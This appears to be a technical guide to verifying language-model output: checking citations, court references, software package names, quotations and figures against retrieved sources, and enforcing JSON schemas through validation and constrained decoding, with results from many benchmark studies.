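They tested a plain DOI lookup, twelve language models working from memory, models that could make up to five tool calls, and their own rule-based program, bibtex-updater. They also tested a two-stage cascade, in which bibtex-updater passes the entries it cannot decide to a language model with search tools. These are some of the results on the 1,119 entries of the development set:

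| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Cascade of bibtex-updater and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

The DOI lookup caught 57% of the easy errors but only 12% of the medium ones and 9% of the hard ones. It can't flag an entry just for lacking a DOI, since only 46% of the genuine entries had one.

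In the cascade, bibtex-updater decided 882 entries and forwarded 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged 151 to be hallucinated and two to be valid, and left 84 undecided. The researchers counted the undecided entries as flagged. Kim and colleagues note that the result is an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and its stages partly mirror the benchmark's categories. On a second set of 831 entries, the cascade's false positive rate rose to 5.8%. Because the second stage is a language model, a developer who wants a fully deterministic check has to compare the figures for bibtex-updater alone.

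A fairer test of bibtex-updater used 341 references that ChatGPT had written on 42 topics. Two other researchers, Walters and Wilder, had checked these references by hand in 2023. The tool caught 92.9% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the good ones. It caught every wholly invented work but only three of the 12 real works cited with the wrong authors.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Four of the 14 types are citations of real works with wrong details. If a conference treats flags on those citations as false accusations, bibtex-updater ranks above the cascade. An organisation should choose its definition before it compares tools.

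### Why one failed lookup is weak evidence

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised its false positive rate. Kim and colleagues traced this to its tendency to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match. They then removed the model and applied fixed rules to title searches in the Crossref database, the open index OpenAlex and the preprint server arXiv.

| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
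|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if none has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

No database holds every paper, and different databases lack different papers. Suppose that each of three databases lacks 30% of genuine papers and that the gaps are independent. A checker that flags a citation when any database lacks the paper will wrongly flag 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of genuine papers, and adding databases raises that rate. If the checker flags a citation only when none of the databases has the paper, the rate is 0.3³, or under 3%, and adding databases lowers it.

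The "none" rule has a low detection rate because most of the altered entries kept a title close to a real one. bibtex-updater therefore also flags an entry when a database's record of the work contradicts the reference, which is much better evidence than finding no record.

A lookup that fails for technical reasons does not show whether the source exists, so the code should record the result as unknown and try again. If it treats a refusal or a timeout as "no record", an expired key will make it flag every genuine paper. During the tests, Semantic Scholar refused the researchers' access key on every request, and OpenAlex had begun to require a key in early 2026.

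Existing tools still wrongly flag many genuine references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 genuine references. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 genuine ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to gaps in the databases and partly to faulty extraction of references from PDF files. A layer that checks a model's output can avoid extraction errors by having the model supply each reference as separate fields.

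### How many flags are right

Suppose a conference checks 1,000 references, of which 20 are fabricated. The DOI lookup catches 21.8% of the 20, about 4, and wrongly flags 4.3% of the other 980, about 42. The same calculation for other checkers gives:

| Checker | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| Flag if any of three databases has no match | 17 | 714 | 2% |
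| bibtex-updater | 16 | 50 | 25% |
| Cascade | 20 | 36 | 35% |

Even with the cascade's upper-bound figures, nearly two in three flags are wrong, so an editor who acted on them without checking would mostly accuse honest authors.

In published papers, fabrications may be much rarer than 2%. Xu and colleagues ran their checker on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers. It flagged 2,530, and a team of 16 people spent about a month reviewing them and found 739 invalid, a precision of 29%. The confirmed invalid references were about 0.03% of the total, and at that rate fewer than one in 100 of the HALLMARK cascade's flags would be right. Xu and colleagues' checker did better because it wrongly flagged only about eight genuine references in 10,000. It searched a local bibliography and Google Scholar, then the general web, and then parsed the reference again in case the first attempt had garbled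 it. It flagged only references that failed at every step. Nobody reviewed the references that passed, so the detection rate is unknown. The checker also compared only titles, so it would have missed real titles with invented authors.

By contrast, fabricated references are common when a layer checks a model's own output. When Naser asked ten commercial models for references from memory, a pipeline of three databases classed between 11.4% and 56.8% of them as hallucinated, depending on the model. A check of 75 of these flagged references found that eight were real. If 300 of 1,000 references are fabricated, about 68% of the DOI lookup's flags and 92% of the cascade's are correct. False alarms also matter less here, because dropping a genuine reference makes a chatbot only slightly less useful, whereas rejecting an honest paper from a conference does real harm.

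### Looking up court cases

American court citations suit a lookup well because they follow a fixed form. In "576 U.S. 644", the first number is a volume, the letters name a reporter (a series of published decisions), and the last number is the page where the case begins. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a free service that finds every such citation in a text and searches for it among the 18.1 million in CourtListener, the organisation's database. It returns one of five codes for each citation, and the layer needs a different response to each:

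| Code | Meaning | What the layer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The database has the citation | Compare the case name with the one in the draft |
| 300 | The citation matches several cases | Look for the draft's case name among them |
| 404 | The form is valid but the database has no match | Search elsewhere before calling it fake |
| 400 | The reporter is unknown | Flag it |
| 429 | The request exceeded a limit | Look it up again later |

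A code of 200 is not enough for a pass, because a model can attach a real citation to the wrong case. The volume and page of the invented Varghese decision belonged to a different case, so a lookup by number alone would have found a match. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give another example from a model's output, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The citation exists, but the case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

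A 404 doesn't prove fabrication either. Liu and colleagues built a test set from real appeal briefs, and CourtListener returned nothing for 129 of the correct citations in it. When they had language models check the briefs with search tools, Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% of these 129 citations as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 24.0%, because it more often searched elsewhere before deciding.

The service does not look up statutes, law journals or short forms such as "id.", and it returns an empty list when it finds no citations. A draft whose only citation is to an invented statute may therefore get the same result as a draft that cites nothing, so code should not treat an empty list as a pass. The service also limits users to 250 citations per request and 60 citations per minute. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations, which would take about five requests and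 17 minutes to check.

A real, correctly named case may still be useless because a later court has overturned it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a database that tracks how later decisions treated each case. Hicks notes that commercial citators require a paid subscription and that Free Law Project is still building a free one.

### When records are late, wrong or planted

An existence check can give different answers at different times because the databases it searches change. A new paper may be missing from every database for a while, so code should treat a recent reference as unresolved if it finds no match. Records may also contain mistakes. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a paper whose title Semantic Scholar had cut short, which prevented a match with the paper's own record.

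Models also attach real identifiers to invented works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises an early study of ChatGPT in which all five references on a medical topic had invented titles, and their PubMed identifiers led to unrelated articles. A check that only resolved the identifiers would have passed all five. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating an identifier match only as a candidate, which a language model then compares with the reference. The system runs a second review when the identifier resolves but the titles differ.

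Khajavi and colleagues also separate minor errors, such as a wrong year, from references to works that do not exist. This distinction is useful for repairs because, when the title and authors clearly identify a work, code can replace the model's version of the reference with the database record, as it does when it writes a closed reference list. If the identifier and title lead to different works, code can't determine which one the model relied on, so it should remove the reference.

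An invented source can also appear in a search engine. *HalluCitation Matters* reports that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper, supposedly from a 2024 conference on computational linguistics. A title search on Google Scholar would have wrongly confirmed that the paper existed. A record that a publisher deposited, or a copy of the paper itself, is better evidence than a search engine entry.

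With software, an attacker can create the record on purpose. Programs often rely on packages of shared code, which developers install by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register an unused name. If a model tends to invent a particular name, an attacker can publish malicious code under it and wait for someone to install it on the model's advice. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. An existence check won't catch it, because the attacker has registered the name.

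In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 responses to programming questions from five recent models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, depending on the model, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. Within six months, about 1% of the invented names had been registered. Part of the list was accidentally public during that time, but those names were registered at about the same rate as the others. Someone uploaded malware under one name after the experiment, and at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

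Churilov corrected earlier versions of these figures, which relied on outdated saved lists of package names. The earlier code also counted some correct import statements as inventions, because a package's name can differ from the name programs use to import it. The corrected study queried each live registry in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It classified a name as absent only if all four queries found it absent, and as unknown if there was any error or disagreement. It also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's response, so that a package registered afterwards still counted as invented.

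That method excludes lookalike packages that already existed when the model named them, and these may be common. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run locally and flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions as hallucinated. About half of those were already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have passed them. The study flagged these because a classifier rated their descriptions as suspicious, but at least one was flagged wrongly, since `taskgraph` is a Mozilla project.

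A verification layer can reduce the risk by refusing packages that are only a few weeks old, though an attacker can register a name early and wait. Checking packages against a company's list of approved packages is more reliable, because registering a name on PyPI does not add it to that list.

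## Checking quotations and figures against the retrieved text

An existence check passes any citation to a real source, even if the model has invented what the source contains. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct volume and page, but attributed to it a quotation that does not appear in the opinion. Code can catch this error by searching the opinion for the quoted words, and it can check figures in a similar way. A match shows only that the words or numbers are in the source, not that the source supports the claim it is cited for.

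### Matching a quotation

The layer compares each quotation with the passage that its marker names, starting with the strictest test:

1. Exact substring: search the passage for the quoted characters, unchanged.
2. Normalised match: convert both texts to the same form and search again. Typical changes merge runs of spaces and line breaks into one space, and replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones.
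3. Quotation with gaps: if the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and search for the fragments in their original order.
4. Fuzzy match: find the stretch of the passage most similar to the quotation, and accept it if the similarity is above a threshold.
5. No match: treat the quotation as invented or wrongly attributed.

The code should record which test a quotation passed, because a fuzzy match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. It should also reject very short quotations before testing them, because in most programming languages an empty string counts as part of every text, and "business days" could come from almost any page of an airline's policy.

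Each loosening rescues some fair quotations and lets some misleading ones through. Suppose retrieval had also found the airline's rule on seat fees:

> Seat-selection fees are not refundable after check-in, unless the airline cancelled the flight. Approved refunds arrive in 5–7 business days.

| Test | Fair quotation that passes | Misleading quotation that also passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "not refundable after check-in" | Seat fees are "refundable after check-in" |
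| Normalised | "5-7 business days", with a plain hyphen | "57 business days", if the code deletes dashes instead of replacing them |
| Gaps | "Seat-selection fees are not refundable … unless the airline cancelled the flight" | "Seat-selection fees are … refundable after check-in" |
| Fuzzy | "unless the airline canceled the flight", in American spelling | "Seat-selection fees are refundable after check-in" |

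Even the exact test can accept a quotation that omits the "not" in "Seat-selection fees are not refundable after check-in", because the model can start quoting at the next word. The fuzzy test can accept the whole sentence with "not" removed. If it counts changed characters, as reference checkers do with titles, the false version scores 92% similarity, because dropping "not" and a space changes only four of the 53 characters. Writing "5 to 7 business days" for "5–7 business days" also takes four character changes, but this harmless rewording scores only 80% because the text is so short. Any threshold that accepts the rewording therefore also accepts the reversal.

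Two additions catch most of these cases. The layer can display the whole source sentence around each quotation, so that the reader sees any "not" the quotation left out. When a quotation has gaps or matches only approximately, code can list the words that differ or are missing, and refuse the quotation if those include a number or a word such as "not", "only" or "unless". This will block some fair quotations, which a person or a judge model can review.

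### How much loosening a layer needs

Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, built a dataset of 1,915 legal questions and answers from Canadian federal statutes. The model that wrote the answers often joined the opening words of a provision to the one sub-paragraph that applied, and left out the text between them. This is a legitimate way to quote a statute, but a plain substring test would have rejected these quotations as fabricated. The researchers therefore sorted quotations into six tiers:

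| Tier | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | The quotation is identical to a stretch of the act |
| Normalised | It is identical once code merges spaces and removes bold and italic markup |
| Cleaned | It is identical once code also removes quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation |
| Assembled | It consists of separate fragments, each of which is in the act word for word |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments are in the act |
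| Unsupported | None of these holds |

They removed every question that had a quotation in the partial or unsupported tier. They then trained a small model on the dataset and applied similar tests to its output. When the model was given the statute, 68.9% of its quotations matched exactly or after merging spaces. Counting reformatted and assembled quotations raised this to 80.2%, so the strict test would have rejected about one in seven of the quotations that code could trace to the act. Without the statute, 83.2% of the model's quotations were untraceable.

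When a quotation has gaps, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the fragments to appear in their original order, which stops a model from rearranging a sentence. It also ignores fragments shorter than ten characters if at least two longer ones remain. An invented short word can therefore pass, as "always" would in "Seat-selection fees are … always … refundable after check-in".

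Quotations from stronger models need less lenient matching. Zhang and colleagues tested models' quotations from medical guidelines, and 99.5% of those from Claude Opus 5 matched exactly. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% matched exactly, another 23.9% matched after normalisation, and 31% failed every test. A developer who uses a strong model can therefore start with strict matching and loosen it only if the logged failures include accurate quotations.

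Fuzzy matching with a low threshold accepts text that is not a quotation. *EVis+* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 passages that its system had presented as quotations from scientific papers. It found that 24.1% matched exactly, and 41.9% were at least 90% similar to a passage in a paper. Another 26.8% were between 60% and 90% similar. *EVis+* classed these as paraphrased but still counted them as grounded, which is reasonable for tracing an idea to its source. A layer that shows text in quotation marks should reject paraphrases, because readers expect the exact words.

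Yang and colleagues searched the whole collection of papers for each quotation and found that 57 of the 1,240 traceable quotations came from a different paper than the one cited. A layer that searched all the passages together would pass such a quotation with the wrong citation marker. A layer should therefore search the cited passage first, and the others only to correct the marker.

A correct quotation can also fail because the code searches the wrong text. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, had a model extract 5.5 million facts about plants and animals, nearly all with a short quotation as evidence. A search of the stored species descriptions found 90.12% of the quotations. Wang traced many of the misses to two faults in the search. The database query put a backslash before every quotation mark in the descriptions, so any quotation containing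 such a mark failed. The evidence for about 246,000 records also came from separate fields that the search did not cover. One of these fields held a species' status under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, and excluding facts about that status raised the match rate to 93.49%. Code can avoid both faults by searching a saved copy of the exact text the model received.

### Letting the model point and code copy

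A developer can avoid misquotation altogether by never displaying the model's version of a quotation. Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, proposed this for medical software in 2024:

1. Split the documents into paragraphs and give each one a unique reference string.
2. Put the retrieved paragraphs into the model's input with their reference strings.
3. Instruct the model to write the reference string whenever it quotes.
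4. Discard any quoted words that the model writes, look up the reference string and insert the stored paragraph. If the string is not in the store, reject the quotation.
5. Show the inserted paragraph on a coloured background, so that users can tell it from the model's own prose.

The displayed quotation is word for word because it has never passed through the model. This works only if each string identifies a single paragraph. Yeung warns that a collection may hold several revisions of one document, so the string should include the version.

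Yeung compared this design with an ordinary retrieval system in a test of 60 questions. No invented text appeared in the coloured boxes, and the hallucination rate outside them was 2%, against 12% for the ordinary system. The share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of about one answer. Willison (2024), in a note also titled *Deterministic Quoting*, called the method a useful improvement but pointed out that the model may still pick misleading quotations.

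*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) removes the model's prose as well. A program numbers the lines of a clinical guideline, the model returns the numbers of the lines that answer a question, and the program prints those lines. On 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital, the researchers compared this with asking the model to copy the relevant sentences. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the printed lines contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, against 83% for copying, but averaged 109 words against 45. Three clinicians from the research team rated 4.2% of the line-based answers irrelevant and found no major omissions. The method did worse on national guidelines averaging about 5,000 words, where GPT-5-mini selected so many lines that its answers averaged 441 words, against 28 for the reference answers.

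Copying whole paragraphs would have kept the "not" in the seat-fee rule, but it does not help when the qualification is in a different paragraph. If a model cites only the airline's passage [1], the reader sees an accurate rule about cancelling but not the restriction to unflown trips, which is in passage [2].

### Checking figures

A figure needs a different test from a quotation, because the same value can appear in several formats and the same number can mean several things. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that checks reports on damaged medical devices. The system accepts the date 03.11.2024 in a report when the source has 2024-11-03, because it converts both to one format before comparing them. It flags the identifier BF-1HTJO when the source has BF-1HTJ0, because the last character is a letter O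 instead of a zero. Dates and amounts therefore need conversion before comparison, but identifiers usually have to match character by character.

The same legal reference can be written in many ways. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had a model summarise Italian tax judgments and list the laws and cases each judgment relied on. A parser converted the references in the judgment and in the model's list to standard identifiers, and code removed any listed reference that was not in the judgment.

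Comparisons of quotations and figures with the retrieved text are exact, but they cover only what the parser recognises. Sigloch and Benzmüller replaced values in reports with wrong ones, and their pattern-based check caught 83% of the wrong values. When they compared whole statements by similarity scores, the detection rate was 72%.

A search for a number on its own also ignores what the number refers to. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. If the model promises $100 for a delayed flight, a search for "100" succeeds because passage [4] contains it. To catch the error, the code has to compare the value beside the right label:

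1. Extract the number from the draft together with its unit and label, such as "delayed flight, dollars per passenger, 100".
2. Find the label in the source.
3. Read the value in the same sentence, table row or record field.
4. Convert both values to the same unit and compare them.

Checking a figure's label against the source works best when the source is a table or database record, because the label is a column heading or field name. Prose can word the same label in many ways, so a developer can have the model write the label, value and marker as separate fields and choose the label from a fixed list. If the code cannot find the label in the source, it should record the figure as unresolved, because the source may use another word.

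Arithmetic between fields can expose errors without any source text. Suppose a refund record lists $180 for the return flight, $24 for seat fees and a total of $240. The items add up to $204, so the record fails the check. But a wrong record can still pass if the model swaps the two amounts, or raises both the fare and the total by $50. Each item must therefore also be compared with the booking. Once the items are right, it is simpler for code to calculate the total than to check the model's total.

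A test for exact equality can reject correctly rounded figures. Yang and colleagues report percentages of 24.1, 41.9 and 26.8 for exact, near-exact and paraphrased quotations. These add up to 92.8, but the reported total is 92.7. Rounding can change each of the four figures by up to 0.05, so the check should allow a difference of up to 0.2. Money should need no such allowance, but code should store it in whole cents because, in the number format most programs use for fractions, 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3.

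### A real quotation may not support the claim

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a real quotation supports the claim it accompanies. They used four American clinical guidelines on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A model wrote 222 questions from particular subsections, so that the guidelines contained material for answering them. Fourteen models then received the same retrieved sections for each question and were told to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim.

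The evaluation ran in four stages:

1. Code split each answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a clinical claim.
2. Code tested whether each claim had a citation.
3. Code searched the cited section for the quotation, allowing for formatting and gaps.
4. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each claim with its quotations and judged whether they supported all of it, part of it or none of it.

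The researchers then used the same judge model to search the retrieved sections again for the evidence that partly supported claims lacked. In this selection of the results, every figure is a percentage of the model's claims:

| Model | Has a citation | Has a matching quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
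| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 attached verified quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Two repeat runs gave 43.4% and 43.2%, so the 37.1% figure is somewhat low. A layer that checked only the quotations would rank Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 equally, although GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported about twice as large a share of its claims.

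Of the 645 claims for which Claude Opus 5 gave a matching quotation, the quotation fully supported 244, partly supported 399 and did not support two. In one example, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. Additions like this accounted for 347 of the 401 claims without full support. In another 40, the claim was stronger than the source, as when a model turns "should" into "must".

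The second search raised the figure for Claude Opus 5 to 85.1%, so for most of the incomplete claims, the missing evidence was in the sections the model had already received. The model had usually quoted too little rather than invented the detail. A verification layer can therefore look for a better quotation before deleting a claim, since deleting every claim without full support would remove many that the guidelines do support.

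Quotations are also more likely to support shorter claims. When Claude Opus 5 wrote sentences of fewer than 25 words, its quotations fully supported 59.3% of them, against 28.1% for sentences of 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 reached 81.0% on the short sentences, so length does not explain the whole difference between models. Wang examined claims that consist of a single value, such as a plant's minimum temperature, and judged that the quotation supported the value in all 100 sampled records. The sample left out safety-critical facts such as toxicity. A developer can therefore ask for one fact per sentence, each with its own quotation.

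All the support figures in the clinical study depend on the judge model. Zhang and colleagues tested it by having two of the paper's authors label 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.86 and 0.81 between the judge and the two people, and 0.85 between the two people. The judge therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, at least on this material. The second search had no such validation, so the recovered figures are less certain.

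### Where code hands over to a judge

Code can sometimes show that a quotation does not support a claim before a judge reads either. For example, it can require every number in a claim to appear in the quotation. The aspirin claim fails this test because the number 12 is not in its quotation. Zhang and colleagues' other printed example of an unsupported addition, a claim about statins that gives several doses, also fails because its quotation contains no numbers. Similar rules can flag a claim that uses "must" where the source has only "should".

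A claim can pass these tests without being supported by its source. One of the scientists who assessed Yang and colleagues' system found a claim that carbon dioxide above ten per cent reduces the growth of algae. The quotation was real and the number matched, but the paper's experiment tested only the ten per cent level. Code that compares strings cannot catch this error, because catching it requires understanding what "above" adds to the claim.

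One option is a natural-language-inference model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models are usually small and need little compute. Zhang and colleagues mention *VeriCite* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026), which used one on medical answers and found that only a minority of the cited claims followed from their sources. A general language model, used as a judge, can do the same job and also explain its verdict. Both kinds of model make errors, so a developer needs to know how often.

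Verma measured this for legal citations, using about 2,000 from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Some stayed as they were. Verma altered others by substituting a case from an unrelated document, substituting another case cited in the same document, or changing only the page number within the right case. The judge received the paragraph and the text of the cited source. If the citation named a page, the judge saw only that page. These are some of the results for court opinions:

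| Judge | Unrelated case caught | Case from same document caught | Wrong page caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

All fourteen model configurations caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases, but none caught more than 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions. The best result for wrong pages in briefs was 83%. The models tended to accept a wrong page when it dealt with the same legal topic as the claim. This is also the most likely mistake for a retrieval system, which selects passages because they are on the topic of the question. All of these models have successors, which may do better.

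Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the judges to check that the support was on the cited page. Detection of wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 percentage points for court opinions and by 7 to 36 for briefs, but the judges also flagged more of the correct citations. Even with the original prompt, most flags can be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page, Gemini 3.1 Pro would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag about 105 correct ones, so about 21% of its flags would be right.

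These rates compare the judges' verdicts with labels that Verma assigned by rule, counting altered citations as wrong and the rest as right. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the rule 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings. The analysts also disagreed with one another at times, so human review does not settle every case, and it takes time. In a small trial of Sigloch and Benzmüller's system, an expert spent half as long writing reports but twice as long on the final review.

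The airline can have people review the sentences where an error would be costly, such as a promise of a refund, and let a judge model handle the rest. Code should run before both, because if it finds an invented quotation, neither the reviewer nor the judge model has to decide whether the retrieved text supports that sentence.

### Translating prose into logic

Some commercial products check an answer with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. One is Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a policy as a set of formal logic rules with a list of variables. *VERAFI* (2025) says the service uses language models to translate natural language into SMT-LIB, a standard input format for solvers.

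The airline's cancellation policy, in passages [1] and [2], could become this rule:

may_cancel ⇔ (within_24_hours ∨ airline_cancelled) ∧ ¬flown

The symbols mean "exactly when", "or", "and" and "not", so the assistant may cancel when one of the two grounds applies and the customer has not flown any segment. A check of the draft's first sentence then takes three steps:

1. A language model turns the conversation into premises: airline_cancelled is true and flown is true.
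2. It turns the draft's sentence into a claim: may_cancel is true.
3. The solver looks for values that satisfy the rule, the premises and the claim together. It finds none, so the claim is invalid.

The third step is as reliable as a calculation. The solver also works even when the draft and the policy share no wording, so it can reject a sentence that quotation matching and topic-based judging would both pass.

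The translation can still be wrong. Suppose the model sets `flown` to false because the return flight is still unflown. The rule and premises now imply that the assistant may cancel, so the solver's proof is valid but its conclusion is false for this customer. A model can also make mistakes when it translates the written policy into rules. A person can review those rules once, before anyone uses them, but nobody reviews the translation of each new answer.

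Amazon's service gives each translation a confidence score. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, a translation that scores below a threshold gets the result "translation ambiguous" instead of valid or invalid. However, a misreading with a high confidence score still reaches the solver. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks support only US English, and they return findings without blocking content, which leaves enforcement to the developer.

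Translating the same text several times and comparing the results can reveal some errors. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied this method to requirements for medical-device software and found that it exposed ambiguity. The comparison will not reveal a mistake that appears in every translation.

Comparing only the solver's verdicts is a weaker test, because a wrong translation can still lead to the right verdict. For example, a booking might be ineligible both because the customer has flown and because no ground for cancelling applies. A translation that leaves out the fact that the customer has flown still gives the verdict "invalid". The mistake changes the verdict only for a customer who has flown and has a ground for cancelling. *LeanGuard* (2026) mentions a separate tool trained to find wrong translations that still give the right verdict.

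The safest remedy is to have the model translate only the claim in the draft. The airline's booking system already records whether each segment has been flown, so code can set that variable directly.

### Accurate answers from the wrong passage

Every check so far compares the draft with a source, so none of them catches an error in the source itself. Suppose the airline raised its certificate for cancelled flights from $75 to $100 in June, but the old page is still in the collection and retrieval returns it. The model quotes that page word for word and offers $150 for two passengers. The quotation matches, $75 has the right label, 75 × 2 is 150, and a judge confirms that the passage supports the offer, but the correct amount is $200.

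Code can prevent this error if each passage is stored with the dates it took effect and expired. The layer then excludes any passage that was not in force on the relevant date. Someone has to decide which date is relevant, because some rules depend on when the customer booked and others on when the flight was due to leave.

A current source can also be wrong. Another language model wrote the species descriptions in Wang's project, so a matching quotation shows only that that model wrote those words. Wang therefore does not claim that any individual record is correct. In Yang and colleagues' study, the system correctly reported a paper's claim of 99% accuracy, but a scientist objected because the result seemed implausible. Preventing such errors depends on choosing what goes into the collection and recording who wrote each document and who approved it.

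Retrieval can also miss the passage that matters. Zhang and colleagues knew which section each of their clinical questions came from, so they could count the misses. A keyword search that returned five sections included the right one for 72.5% of questions, and a search by similarity of meaning did so for 79.7%. A language model that chose sections from short summaries included the right one for 91.9% of questions while returning about four sections. These figures slightly understate how often the searches found the answer, because another section sometimes contains it too.

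A miss is most dangerous when the search finds one passage but not another that limits it. If the airline's search had returned passage [1] without passage [2], the promise to cancel the part-flown trip would have looked fully supported, even to a careful reader who had only the retrieved text. The airline can reduce this risk by storing a rule and its exceptions as one passage, or by linking them so that retrieving one always retrieves the other.

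## Validating output structure and constraining generation to a schema

A schema states which fields a record must have and what each may contain, so that code can find the values it has to check. Developers usually write it in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON data. The airline could use this schema for its refund record:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reservation_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^R[0-9]{4}$"},
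    "type": {"type": "string", "enum": ["certificate", "refund"]},
    "passengers": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    "amount_usd": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["reservation_id", "type", "passengers", "amount_usd"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` line lists a field's only permitted values. The last two lines are easy to forget. They override JSON Schema's defaults, which make fields optional and allow extra ones. Without the `required` line, the empty record `{}` would pass.

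### Testing finished text

Schema validation takes two steps, which are two lines in Python:

```python
record = json.loads(text)             # is the text JSON at all?
jsonschema.validate(record, SCHEMA)   # does the record fit the schema?
```

Here are three outputs for the customer whose return flight the airline cancelled:

| Model's output | Result |
|---|---|
| `{"reservation_id": "R4821", "type": "certificate", "passengers": 2,` | Fails the first step, because the record breaks off |
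| `{"reservation_id": "R4821", "type": "certificate", "passengers": "two", "amount_usd": 200}` | Fails the second step, because "two" is not an integer |
| `{"reservation_id": "R4821", "type": "certificate", "passengers": 2, "amount_usd": 300}` | Passes both steps, although the correct amount is 200 |

The wrong type is a realistic mistake. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* uses almost the same example, a booking system that needs the number 2 but may get "two" or the string "2". The third record is the one from the airline draft, and the schema cannot detect its wrong amount.

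When validation fails, the layer can send the error message back to the model and ask for a new record, up to a retry limit. This works with any model, and a good validator covers nearly all of JSON Schema. However, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) note in *JSONSchemaBench* that Python's `jsonschema` library does not check the `format` keyword by default, so a field that should hold a date accepts any string until the developer turns this check on.

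### Blocking illegal tokens during generation

Constrained decoding enforces the schema earlier, while the model is writing. A program first compiles the schema into an automaton or a grammar, from which code can work out what may legally follow any partial record. Generation then repeats these steps for each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at one time:

1. Code advances the automaton past the text written so far.
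2. It computes a mask, which marks every token in the model's vocabulary as legal or illegal at this point.
3. The model gives each token a probability.
4. Code sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and scales up the others until they add up to one.
5. Code picks a token. The token that ends the output is legal only when the record is complete.

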